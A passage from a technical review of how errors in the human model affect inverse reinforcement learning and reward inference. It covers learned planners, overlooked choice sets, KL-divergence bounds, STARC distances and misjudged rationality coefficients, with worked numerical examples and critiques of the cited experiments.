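Shah and colleagues claim in their abstract that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network "dwarfs" the benefit of learning the bias. To measure the loss, they used soft value iteration, which smooths the maximum in the Bellman update so that gradients can pass through an otherwise exact calculation. For the optimal demonstrator, it scored 98.1, against 86.9 for the known-rewards method, a loss of 11.2 points. The known-rewards method's average benefit over the Boltzmann assumption is 9.8 points, so the loss and the benefit are about the same size.

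Other results in the appendix allow a cleaner comparison, because they change one thing at a time.

| Error | Demonstrator | Without the error | With the error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexact planning | Optimal | Exact planner: 98.1 | Network: 87.3 | 10.8 |
| Assuming noise where there is none | Optimal | Assumes optimality: 87.3 | Assumes Boltzmann: 73.9 | 13.4 |
| Assuming no noise where there is some | Boltzmann-rational | Assumes Boltzmann: 90.7 | Assumes optimality: 8.5 | 82.2 |

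The first row measures approximation error, since both learners correctly assume optimality. The other rows measure misspecification error, with both learners using the same network. The loss from overlooking noise is over seven times the loss from inexact planning.

Exact planning does not correct a wrong assumption about noise. Soft value iteration, which also assumes optimality here, scored 8.7 for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, about the same as the network. It averaged 71.9 over all 12 demonstrators, well below both learned planners, but it beat the known-rewards method for the six demonstrators without noise and for the noisy underconfident one (92.1 to 91.2). The abstract's claim therefore holds only where the exact planner's human model is nearly right.

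The claim is more convincing for systematic bias alone. For the five biased demonstrators without noise, the exact planner averaged 95.3 despite wrongly assuming optimality, less than 3 points below its score for the optimal demonstrator. Only myopia lowered the score much, to 87.5. But the scoring is lenient. Shah explained to Filan that it mostly tests whether the learner finds the square with the highest reward, and a biased person who ends up on that square reveals which one it is. A measure that compares whole rewards, such as EPIC distance, might have shown a larger error.

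The experiments lack an important comparison with an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise. Shah told Filan that someone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality would do better without the network. If exact planning added the same 10.8 points as it did for the optimal demonstrator, this learner would average about 90.5, roughly level with the known-rewards method. That is only a guess, but it makes the practical case for learning the planner look weaker than the 9.8-point lead suggests.

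The paper's text and appendix disagree on the optimal-start method's score for the optimal demonstrator. The text gives 86.2, but the appendix lists that score for a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and the rewards. The paper describes the method as adjusting both together, and that version scored 88.5. Using the alternating variant would lower the average from 86.4 to 85.0, which is too little to affect the comparison.

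Shah and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations at 8,000, so they did not measure sampling error. Some of the apparent approximation error may be sampling error, because the network learned to plan from examples and might have planned better with more of them.

### Later work: fewer biases to learn, or no planner at all

Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) is one such attempt. It assumes that several experts pursue the same reward and differ only in how heavily they discount the future, then infers the reward and each expert's discount factor. Earlier methods did not deal with unknown discount factors.

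In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples from tasks with known rewards. They prove that, as examples accumulate, the inferred reward converges on the average of all the rewards that could lie behind the behaviour, weighted by their probability. In that limit there is no misspecification error, but the same behaviour may still fit several rewards. The proof rules out approximation error by assuming that the network can represent the right answer and that training finds it. It also assumes that new people behave like those in the examples, so a person with an unfamiliar bias would reintroduce misspecification error.

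They reran the 2019 benchmark with 5,000 policies for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 whose rewards had to be inferred, over 30 trials. For every demonstrator, the direct method came close to the maximum score and equalled or beat the known-rewards method. The large loss in 2019 therefore came from that particular network and from inferring rewards backwards through it, and other ways of learning from data can avoid it. The direct method may have had another advantage, because its examples show what rewards on these grids usually look like, while the 2019 methods allowed any reward on any square.

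Schwarzer and colleagues also varied the amount of data, but on different tasks. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal, or pick up an object and carry it there. In the demonstrations, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal. The learner received ten demonstrations per task, and reinforcement learning then trained a policy on the inferred reward. A score of 1 means being at the goal, and 0 means being no nearer than at the start. "Labels" in the table are states for which the learner received the true reward during training.

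| Training tasks | Reach, 100 labels per task | Reach, 10,000 labels per task | Pick and place, 100 labels per task | Pick and place, 10,000 labels per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.96 on reaching and 0.90 on picking and placing. For reaching, the shortfall fell from 0.46 with the least data to 0.03 with the most. This shortfall is sampling error in the learned link between behaviour and reward, which serves as a human model. Learning that link from data replaces an error that more data would not remove with one that shrinks with each additional task.

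For picking and placing, a shortfall of 0.12 remains even with the most data. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute failures on this task partly to the network's limited capacity (approximation error) and partly to labels that missed some of the states a policy might visit, so the policy could exploit mistakes in the inferred reward. A variant that inferred the goal's position instead of a reward avoided this problem and scored 0.93 on reaching with only 80 tasks, but it works only if the designer already knows that the position is the only thing to infer.

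A consistent bias did less harm than noise, provided that the learner could undo it. In another test, the arm reached for a displaced point

$$t = o + \alpha\,(g - o)$$

where g is the goal, o is a fixed centre and α sets the bias, all in the horizontal plane. At α = 1 the arm reaches for the goal itself, and at α = −1 for its mirror image. The learner inferred nearly optimal policies when the displacement was reversible. At α = 0 the arm reaches for the same point whatever the goal, so the horizontal position of the goal is ambiguous and further demonstrations can't reveal it.

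Schwarzer and colleagues also tried adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations that circle the mirror image. This standard method assumes the demonstrator is near-optimal. It scored −1.58 on reaching, so the arm ended up much further from the goal than it began. The direct method scored 0.50 even with a sixteenth of the tasks and a hundredth of the labels per task. In this case a false human model reduced performance far more than a shortage of data did, but the experimenters had designed the demonstrations to be misleading. The standard method also learned each task separately, without reward labels, and they suspect that these tasks violate some of its other assumptions.

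## Being wrong about which options the person considered

The simulated people in the experiments so far chose badly in various ways, but nobody varied the options open to them. A real person may overlook an option or be unable to carry it out. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a workshop paper, gives the example of someone shopping for peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A learner that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

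An option the person never considered still adds a term to the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so the learner treats it as an option the person rejected.

### Five ways to get the set wrong

If the person picks an option outside the assumed set, the choice reveals that the set is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the learner then fall back on a safe policy. They study cases where the chosen option is in both the real set and the assumed one, so the choice doesn't reveal the error. They sort these cases into five classes by how the two sets relate and whether the best option across both was available to the person.

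| Class | Assumed set, compared with the real one | Was the best option open to the person? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Yes |
| A2 | Adds options the person didn't have | Yes |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Yes |
| B2 | Adds options the person didn't have | No |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | No |

There is no B1, because an assumed set that lies inside the real one can't contain an option the person lacked. The peanut shopper belongs to B2 if the cheap pack was the better buy.

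### One demonstration per trial

The experiment used four grids of 20 by 20 squares. A simulated person starts in the upper-left corner and may move to any neighbouring square, diagonals included. Squares contain varying amounts of lava, and the lower-right square is a goal worth 2. The walk ends at the goal or after 35 steps. The learner is given the value of the goal and must infer two other weights, one on lava and one on each step.

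For each grid, Freedman and colleagues listed every route that is optimal under at least one candidate reward. From this list they randomly drew six pairs of real and assumed sets per class, for a total of 24 trials per class over the four grids. In each trial, the person demonstrated the best route in the real set once. The learner then ran Bayesian inference twice with the Boltzmann-rational model, first with the real set and then with the assumed one, and planned a route from each result.

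Regret in this study is the true reward of the route planned by a learner that knew the real set of options, minus that of the route planned by a learner that assumed the wrong set. Both learners saw the same single demonstration, so the figures leave out whatever both lost by seeing only one. Regret is negative when the wrong set happens to lead to the better route. The standard errors in the table are the reported standard deviations divided by √24.

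| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Standard error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.10 | not given |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.10 | not given |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.17 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 1.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | 1.30 | 24.73 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so in a typical trial the wrong set changed the learner's beliefs but did not reduce its reward. All five means, including B3's, are less than two standard errors from zero.

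### Why some of the errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the average regret from assuming the wrong choice set is zero. Suppose the person would choose the same route from set X as from set Y. Let R(X) be the true reward that the learner earns if it sees this route and assumes set X, and define R(Y) similarly. The regret is R(X) − R(Y) when X is real and the learner assumes Y, and R(Y) − R(X) when Y is real and the learner assumes X. If the two cases are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

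Exchanging the sets turns an A1 case into an A2 case, so those two classes cancel. It turns an A3 case into another A3 case, so A3 should average zero by itself, which is consistent with the measured mean of −0.001. The proof doesn't extend to the B classes, because a person offered the assumed set would have chosen a different, better route.

The errors cancel only if both kinds of mistake are equally common. If a developer's learner always assumes too few options, it produces only A1 cases, with no A2 cases to offset them.

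The published figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, in both mean and spread. Independent random draws would be very unlikely to produce that, so the A2 trials were presumably the A1 trials with the sets exchanged, which makes the two rows a single result. The sign of that result is doubtful, since 0.04 is less than half a standard error. The quartiles don't reliably show the sign, because the paper prints A1's lower quartile above its upper one.

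### How a learner comes to believe the opposite

In one of the paper's examples, the person has only two routes, both poor, and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the assumed set contains this route and several better ones but not the other poor route (a B3 case), the chosen route is the longest in the set and has the most lava. The learner then concludes that the person likes lava and long walks, when the person dislikes both.

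In the matching B2 case, the assumed set also contains the poor route that the person turned down. The learner can then infer that the person dislikes lava, and its only error is about the length of the walk. A complete reversal requires the chosen option to be the worst in the assumed set. In B2 this can happen only if the person had a single option, as the peanut shopper did.

A reversal can lead to much larger penalties on these grids. The goal is 19 diagonal moves from the start, but a learner that seeks out lava and long walks may collect penalties for all 35 steps.

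A few such cases account for most of the B3 mean. The 24 regrets add up to about 49.4, and the largest, 24.7, is half of that; without it the mean would be 1.07. The standard deviation is so large that at least one other trial must have had a regret above 11, so the two together make up over 70% of the total. The experiment shows that a reversal can happen and can lead to a large regret. But the average regret from a B3 mistake could be far from 2, and another 24 trials might easily give a very different figure.

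Random sets are also unrealistic, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge, so they based one case on a plausible human habit. On a fifth grid, the person considers only routes that finish at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean "end". The learner treats the goal as one feature among several, so its set includes one more route, which avoids the lava but doesn't finish at the goal. When the person demonstrates a long route through lava, the learner assumes they turned down the lava-free route and draws badly wrong conclusions. This one extra option led to a regret of 0.666, almost three times the B2 average. This is a single grid designed to show the problem, so we can't tell from it how common such cases are.

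### More demonstrations can entrench the mistake

With only one demonstration per trial, the experiment can't show whether more data would correct the error or make it worse. A calculation with invented numbers suggests what a learner would infer from a shopper who never notices the cheap pack. Suppose the cheap pack is truly better by 1, β is 1, and the learner starts with even odds on this reward and its opposite. A learner that correctly models the shopper as seeing only one pack learns nothing from the purchases and stays at 50%. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both gives the true reward a probability of 27% after one purchase, 0.7% after five and 0.005% after ten.

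The learner can still infer the wrong preference if the shopper only sometimes notices the cheap pack. When the shopper notices it, they buy it 73% of the time. In the long run, the learner correctly infers that the shopper prefers the cheap pack only if it makes up more than half of all purchases, which means the shopper has to notice it on more than 68% of trips. If they notice it on half of their trips, the learner converges on a preference of 0.55 for the flashy pack.

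Economists encountered this problem much earlier, because shops and surveys rarely record what a customer looked at. *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) discusses it for the multinomial logit, the economists' name for the Boltzmann-rational model with several options. Wrongly adding options to a consumer's choice set causes misspecification error, or in economists' terms, makes the estimates inconsistent.

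### Should a learner assume too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise assuming a large set, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The second reason is better, because a set that contains every real option can't fall into B3, where the very large losses occurred. The benefit in A2 may be just noise.

A larger set also includes options that the person didn't have. If one of these is better than every option the person did have, the result is B2, as in the goal example. An assumed set inside the real one always gives A1, provided that it includes the person's choice and the person chose the best option available. The reported means are 0.04 for A1, −0.04 for A2 and 0.228 for B2, where higher is worse. Taken at face value, they imply that a larger set does better on average than a smaller one only if the person lacked the best option in fewer than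 about 30% of cases. That threshold is very rough because the standard errors are 0.10 or more, but the data don't support a general preference for large sets. A larger set that still omits some real options can also lead to B3.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite, erring toward assuming too few options. Their example is a person with limited control of an assistive robot arm, who tries to carry a cup of coffee upright but can't help tilting it. A learner that assumes the person could have produced any motion of the arm will conclude that they wanted to spill some. The paper proves that if people always choose the best option they have, a learner that assumes too many options can become certain of a wrong reward. If it assumes too few, at worst it learns nothing and keeps its prior.

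The learner can't wait to see all of the person's options, because people who are trying to teach seldom demonstrate the bad ones. If someone can either tilt the cup or overturn it, and β is 5, the chance that they overturn it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. So Jonnavittula and Losey generate a small set of options from the demonstrations, adding versions with random deviations, fewer joystick commands, or steadier commands.

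The experimenters tested this with ten students, who used a joystick to steer a robot arm in three tasks and gave three to five demonstrations of each. They assigned the reward that the students pursued, so they could check the inferred weights against it. The small set gave lower error and regret than a set of all possible motions. But the experimenters had made the controls so awkward that nobody could demonstrate the desired motion, and a learner that assumes every motion was possible is bound to do badly in those conditions.

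The two studies also differ on confidence. In the grids, A1 made the learner overconfident and A2 made it underconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove that adding options can only make the learner more confident. Their proof assumes a perfectly rational person, and the result can fail when choices are noisy. For example, a person picks option c over option a. Under one candidate reward, c is worth 1 and a is worth 0, and under the other the values are reversed. With β at 1 and even prior odds, the choice raises the probability of the first candidate to 73%. If the learner adds a third option worth 0.9 under the first candidate and −3 under the second, that probability is only 62%, because the third option makes the choice of c much less likely under the first candidate. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated noisy people in four tasks,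 and the larger set still made the learner overconfident. The effect probably depends on which options the learner adds.

Econometric theory gives some support to small sets, since a logit model can recover the true preferences from a subset of the real options. However, Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that this generally requires a correction for how the analyst picked the subset:

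$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{\exp\big(V_i + \ln \pi(D \mid i)\big)}{\sum_{j \in D} \exp\big(V_j + \ln \pi(D \mid j)\big)}$$

V is the value of an option, D is the subset, and π(D | j) is the probability that the analyst would have arrived at D if the person had chosen j. The correction cancels if this probability is the same for every option in D, as it is when the analyst adds unchosen options at random. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) likewise tightened their definition of a valid subset in their *Correction*.

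The set that Jonnavittula and Losey generate probably doesn't meet this condition. It consists of a demonstration and simplified versions of it. If the person had given one of the simplified versions instead, the program would have simplified that one further and produced a different set. Their learner omits the correction, so it may overrate whatever the simplified versions lack. It is safer to build the set from options the person has chosen before. Guevara shows that the correction fades as past choices accumulate, if the person's tastes, the options they consider and the features of those options stay the same.

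### Overlooked options in real choices

Limited choice sets appear to be common outside simulations. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examines the deductibles that households chose for car collision insurance, and concludes that the choices of more than three in four households can be explained only if their choice sets were limited. That conclusion rests on a model of how households weigh risk, because nobody recorded which deductibles they had considered.

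The assumption about which options a person considered can also change which option appears to be the favourite. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what share of cereal sales each brand would have if every buyer considered all the brands. In one market, Kellogg's estimated share is 29%, the highest of five, when the analysis treats the brands each buyer considered as known. The estimate falls to 10% when the analysis treats them as unobserved. The true shares are unknown, so the comparison can't establish which estimate is right.

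Researchers can sometimes tell from people's choices that they overlooked something. If buyers consider every product, a change in the price of A affects sales of B as much as the same change in the price of B affects sales of A. This symmetry does not hold when a product's price or other features also affect whether people consider it. Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, used the asymmetry to estimate how often people consider each product. They tested the method in a laboratory experiment where they knew what participants had considered, and recovered both the preferences and the probabilities of consideration from the final choices alone. More data can therefore reduce this error if the features of the options vary, but more of the peanut shopper's purchases at fixed prices would not help.

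People may also neglect an option they can see. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses 31,854 judgements by 25 people, who chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. When someone looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log-odds of their choosing it were 0.91 higher, about the same difference as if that bar had been one full step closer to the target. Participants looked where they pleased, so they may have looked longer at a bar partly because they were already choosing it. Both bars were always on the screen, so this measures uneven attention and doesn't test what happens when a person misses an option entirely.

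## How fast reward error grows as the human model gets worse

The experiments so far compared a correct human model with a few wrong ones. In 2022, Hong and colleagues asked whether slightly improving an imperfect human model also improves the inferred reward. If a slight fault could ruin the inference, most work on better models would be wasted.

They measured the fault in the human model with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions:

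$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}\right]$$

Here π is the person's real policy, π̃ is the policy that the human model predicts for the true reward, and the average is over the states in the data. The divergence is zero if the two policies match. The reward error is the squared parameter distance.

### A tiny fault can cause a huge error

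The first theorem is discouraging because it shows that, however small a divergence we allow, someone can design a bias within that limit that makes the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. The example is a bandit, a task in which the person repeatedly faces the same choice.

An example with invented numbers shows how such an error can arise. A person chooses between two options, one of which is better by 10. The Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 predicts about 45 mistakes per million choices, but the person makes only about 2 per billion. To explain so few mistakes, the learner has to infer a difference of 20 instead of 10, so its squared error is 100. Yet the KL divergence is only 0.000045, because the real and predicted policies both pick the better option almost every time. An observer would typically need tens of thousands of choices to notice that the model was wrong.

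### When the error stays in proportion

The second theorem is more hopeful. Write θ\* for the true reward parameter and θ̃ for the one the learner infers. If the human model is strongly log-concave with constant c, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

so halving the divergence halves the limit on the expected squared error.

If you plot the logarithm of the probability of the observed behaviour against the reward parameter, a log-concave model gives a curve with a single hill. Under a strongly log-concave model, the hill also bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, so it can't have a flat top or slopes that straighten out. Hong and colleagues describe a natural case that breaks the condition, so not every sensible model meets it.

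With unlimited data, the learner picks θ̃, the reward parameters that maximize the average log-likelihood under its human model. Because of the curvature, the average log-likelihood at the true parameters θ\* is below this maximum by at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ̃ and θ\*. The maximum can't exceed the true model's average log-likelihood, because no model can predict the person's actions better on average than the person's real probabilities do. The true model's average log-likelihood exceeds that of the learner's model at θ\* by exactly the KL divergence. So c/2 times the squared error is at most the KL divergence.

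The two-answer example from the first section makes a good test. A was truly better by 0.2, the judges had a bias of 0.5 towards B, and the learner converged on −0.3, so the squared error is 0.25. The real judges pick A 42.6% of the time, while the model predicts 55% at the true difference of 0.2, which gives a KL divergence of 0.031. For the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the curvature is p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability of choosing A. The condition must hold for every reward the learner might consider, so c depends on how large a reward difference the learner allows.

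| Reward differences allowed | c | Limit on the squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.244 | 0.254 | 0.25 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.197 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.0066 | 9.3 | 0.25 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.000045 | 1,370 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the limit is almost exactly the actual error. The limit becomes useless as the range of allowed differences widens, because the hill straightens out where choices are nearly certain. If the learner allows differences of any size, no positive c works and the theorem doesn't apply. The careful chooser from the previous example falls in this region. Its divergence was almost 700 times smaller than in the two-answer example, yet its squared error was 400 times larger. So the two theorems are consistent, and the second helps only if someone can rule out extreme rewards in advance.

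### What the bound is worth for false dynamics

A common fault is to be wrong about what the person thinks their actions will do. For this case, Hong and colleagues derive a limit that is proportional to the error in the transition probabilities. Leaving c aside, it multiplies that error by

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. The discount rate enters through a square because a long horizon hurts twice. More future reward is at stake, and the person's mistaken belief affects every later step as well as the next one.

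With 5 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the factor is 10/0.0001, or 100,000. If c is 1 and the unknown parameter lies between 0 and 1, the squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the error in the transition probabilities is below 1 in 100,000. Nobody could realistically expect to know a person's beliefs that precisely. At a discount rate of 0.9 the factor falls to 1,000, which is still too large for the bound to be reassuring.

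With a loose bound, theory can't rule out large errors here, but the actual errors may still be small, which is why the experiments matter.

### The experiments, from gridworlds to ten people

Hong and colleagues first used three gridworlds, where the simulated person either had false beliefs about the dynamics or was myopic. They then used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. There, the demonstrator either had false beliefs about how the craft moves or was still learning to fly it.

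For the last experiment, the researchers collected data from 10 people. They trained a policy to imitate these people, treated it as the true human, and moved the assumed model towards it step by step.

In line with the second theorem, the inferred reward approached the true one as the assumed model approached the demonstrator's behaviour. This is encouraging because the biases were plausible ones rather than ones designed to cause the most damage.

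The experiments remove almost all sampling error. The gridworld runs use exact state distributions instead of a finite sample. The Lunar Lander runs use 10 datasets of 10,000 observations each, so chance does enter, but Hong and colleagues remove much of its effect by defining the true parameter, θ\*, as the one that best fits the dataset under the true human model. With a correct model, the error is therefore zero for a dataset of any size.

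In the two-answer example, suppose A wins 50 of 100 comparisons, when the expected number was about 43. The learner infers a difference of zero. Someone who knew about the bias of 0.5 would infer 0.5 from the same data, so under this definition 0.5 counts as the truth and the learner's error is 0.5. But the real difference is 0.2, so the learner's estimate is off by only 0.2. The definition isolates misspecification error, but it means that readers can't use the study to decide whether to improve the model or collect more data.

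The study also assumes that one reward fits the data better than any other. This assumption is much easier to satisfy when the reward is one number, as in these experiments. A learner with thousands of reward parameters might find many rewards that fit equally well.

The experiment with human data used a clone, which may not behave as the people would. It is also limited because the experimenters knew the clone's policy and could move the assumed model straight towards it. A psychologist improving a human model doesn't know the people's true policy, and a revision can predict most actions better but do worse on the few that reveal the reward. The theorem covers such revisions under strong log-concavity, but the experimenters did not test them.

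### Errors that a learner can and can't tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached more pessimistic conclusions about false dynamics and wrong discounting, the same faults that Hong and colleagues tested. They also assumed unlimited data, and so also left out sampling error. They asked whether a learner with a given false model is guaranteed to infer a reward equivalent to the true one, and did not measure the size of the error. They used two standards of equivalence: the weaker requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

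By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is quite robust. It works for anyone who has some chance of taking each action and is most likely to take the best one in every state. Suppose someone takes the best of three actions 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A Boltzmann learner will still infer the correct best action, even though this behaviour isn't Boltzmann-rational. But it will also infer that the other two actions are equally bad, even if one is much worse. It can therefore rank policies incorrectly, and by the stronger standard the model tolerates only a wrong β. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no errors by either standard.

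The condition on the best action excludes many systematic biases. For example, a myopic walker always goes to the nearer, smaller reward, so their most likely action is the wrong one and the guarantee doesn't apply.

None of the standard models tolerates any error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities, because a reward can contain large amounts that cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain this with a task in which someone can go straight to the finish or pass through a side state first. Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.99 but the real rate is 0.98. If we add 99 to the reward for entering the side state and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it, the two changes cancel out at the assumed rate but not at the real one.

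| Discount rate | Gain on entering | Discounted loss on leaving | Net change in the value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (assumed) | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 0.98 (real) | 99 | 98 | +1 |

At a discount rate of 0.99, the change makes no difference to behaviour, so the learner can't tell the altered reward from the original. At 0.98, the altered reward makes the detour more attractive by 1. If the original reward favoured the direct route by 0.5, the detour is the better route under the altered reward. A closer guess at the discount rate doesn't solve the problem, because even at 0.9899, making the two cancelling amounts larger could restore the full effect.

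Wrong transition probabilities cause the same trouble when the reward depends on where a move ends. In another of their examples, the learner believes that every move succeeds, but on the real, slippery grid a move to the right goes straight or to either diagonal with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for all three outcomes, and another might give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, so they encourage going right equally there. If every move succeeded, the first reward would still encourage going right, but the second would discourage it.

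The 2022 paper left open how serious this is, because its standards are all-or-nothing. It acknowledged that if the assumed discount rate is close to the real one, the best policies under the inferred reward will presumably be similar to those under the true reward. For the later paper, Skalse and Abate replaced the two standards with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 for rewards that rank policies in the same order to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. They proved that any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. Almost any two rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee of 0.5 is hardly better than picking a reward at random.

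They proved a similar result for any small change in the person's policy. Under every continuous human model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, some rewards produce nearly the same behaviour but rank policies in opposite orders. The simplest case is a very weak preference and its reverse, which both lead to nearly random choices. Excluding rewards with small numbers doesn't help, because a very weak preference can be added to large shaping terms that have no effect on behaviour.

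### Do the results conflict?

Skalse and Abate criticize the use of squared distance in Hong and colleagues' study, for the reasons given in the first section. They also object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, and that the study doesn't establish whether strong log-concavity holds under typical circumstances. They add that Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

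The theorems are consistent with each other. In the detour example, the learner's model gives the observed behaviour the same probability under both rewards, so the likelihood is flat between them. That makes c zero, and the bound of 2/c times the KL divergence is then infinite. So the bound doesn't limit the error in the counterexamples about discounting and dynamics.

The same wrong discount rate causes far less error when only one number is unknown. Suppose someone decides whether to start a task that pays θ after some delay, and their choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The log-odds of starting equal θ times the discount rate raised to the number of steps of delay. A learner with the wrong rate therefore infers too small a θ, by the following amounts.

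| Assumed rate | Real rate | Delay | Error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 step | 1% too small |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 100 steps | 64% too small |
| 0.99 | 0.989 | 100 steps | 10% too small |

The error can be severe when rewards are far off, as they were in the case that produced the factor of 100,000. But Hong and colleagues found in their experiments that it shrinks as the assumed rate approaches the real one. No second reward term cancels the first, so nobody can scale up the damage to make up for a smaller fault in the human model.

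The two teams also measure different things, which matters even when the reward is a single number. The next table shows the careful chooser from above and someone who prefers A by 0.01 but has a bias of 0.02 towards B. For a single choice between two options, the STARC distance is 0 if the learner ranks them correctly and 1 if it reverses them.

| Person | True difference | Inferred difference | KL divergence | Squared error | STARC distance |
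|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful chooser | 10 | 20 | 0.000045 | 100 | 0 |
| Nearly indifferent chooser | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0004 | 1 |

The two faults in the human model are about equally small, but the first is worse by squared error and the second is worse by STARC distance. The first produces a very large squared error, even though the learner still always picks the right option. With the second, the STARC distance is the maximum possible, but picking the wrong option lowers the reward by only 0.01.

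Neither measure is enough alone. The first error is harmful if the machine must weigh this reward against something else, such as cost. The second may be worse than it looks, because near-random choices don't always mean weak preferences. If the person's true β is 0.01 and the learner assumes 1, a true reward difference of 1 gives log-odds of only 0.01, and the learner infers a reward difference of 0.01.

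The nearly indifferent chooser's reward is also hard to infer from too little data, even when the model is correct. By the formula in the first section, it takes about 40,000 comparisons to bring the standard error down to 0.01. Skalse and Abate note that a learner usually estimates the person's policy from samples, so limited data also make the estimated policy slightly wrong. The rewards that are most sensitive to a small fault in the model can therefore be sensitive to sampling error too. But neither team compared the two errors, and Skalse and Abate leave finite-sample bounds to future work in their long article of November 2024.

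Skalse and Abate's results are also about the worst case. A single pair of rewards that the learner might confuse is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if inference would work well for most rewards that people have. People are unlikely, for instance, to want both a bonus of 99 and a penalty of 100 for passing through the same place. Skalse and Abate point out that their negative results may not hold if the reward must belong to a restricted set. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount rate can be harmless because it doesn't affect which policy is best.

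A designer can therefore gain protection by allowing only simple rewards, provided that the true reward is among them. The experiments with one-number rewards are good evidence about a learner restricted in this way, but much weaker evidence about a neural network that can assign any reward to any transition. Nothing in the behaviour would stop such a network from learning one of the rewards in the counterexamples.

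## Over- and underestimating how noisy the person is

A learner that assumes the wrong rationality coefficient β can still rank the options correctly, as the first section explained, because the error only changes the size of the inferred reward. But if that size is fixed in advance, or the learner combines several kinds of answers that differ in reliability, a wrong β can change which reward looks best. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. They note that earlier work often set β to 1 without checking it against any data.

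### What one mistake costs

In an invented example, a person makes five choices, each between two options. Under the true reward, one option is better by 1 each time, and the person picks it four times out of five. Under a rival reward, the option they picked was always better, but only by 0.1. The person's real β is 1, so under the true reward they have a 27% chance of making a mistake on each choice. The learner starts out treating the two rewards as equally likely.

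| Assumed β | Probability of the true reward after the mistake alone | After all five choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 53% |
| 1 | 34% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 0.02% |

With β at 1, the learner treats the mistake as an ordinary slip and still favours the true reward. With β at 5, the mistake has a probability of only 0.7% under the true reward, so the learner assigns that reward almost no probability.

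The right choices can't make up for this. Each has a probability of at least one half under the rival, so it can at most double the odds in favour of the true reward, while there is no limit on how far a mistake can lower them. At β = 5, one mistake divides the odds by 93, and it takes about ten right choices to restore them. The person makes fewer than three right choices per mistake, so the learner moves further towards the rival as data accumulate.

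If the learner assumes a β of 0.1, more data still favour the true reward, but slowly. The average log-odds take about 175 choices to reach a level equivalent to 95% probability, compared with 47 at the correct β. In this example, overestimating β causes misspecification error, while underestimating it has much the same effect as having less data.

### Fitting β on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues used grids of 10 by 10 squares in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward assigns a number to each colour. They scaled these four numbers into a vector of length 1, so a wrong β could not simply change the size of the reward. With 1,000 candidate rewards, the learner could use exact Bayesian inference.

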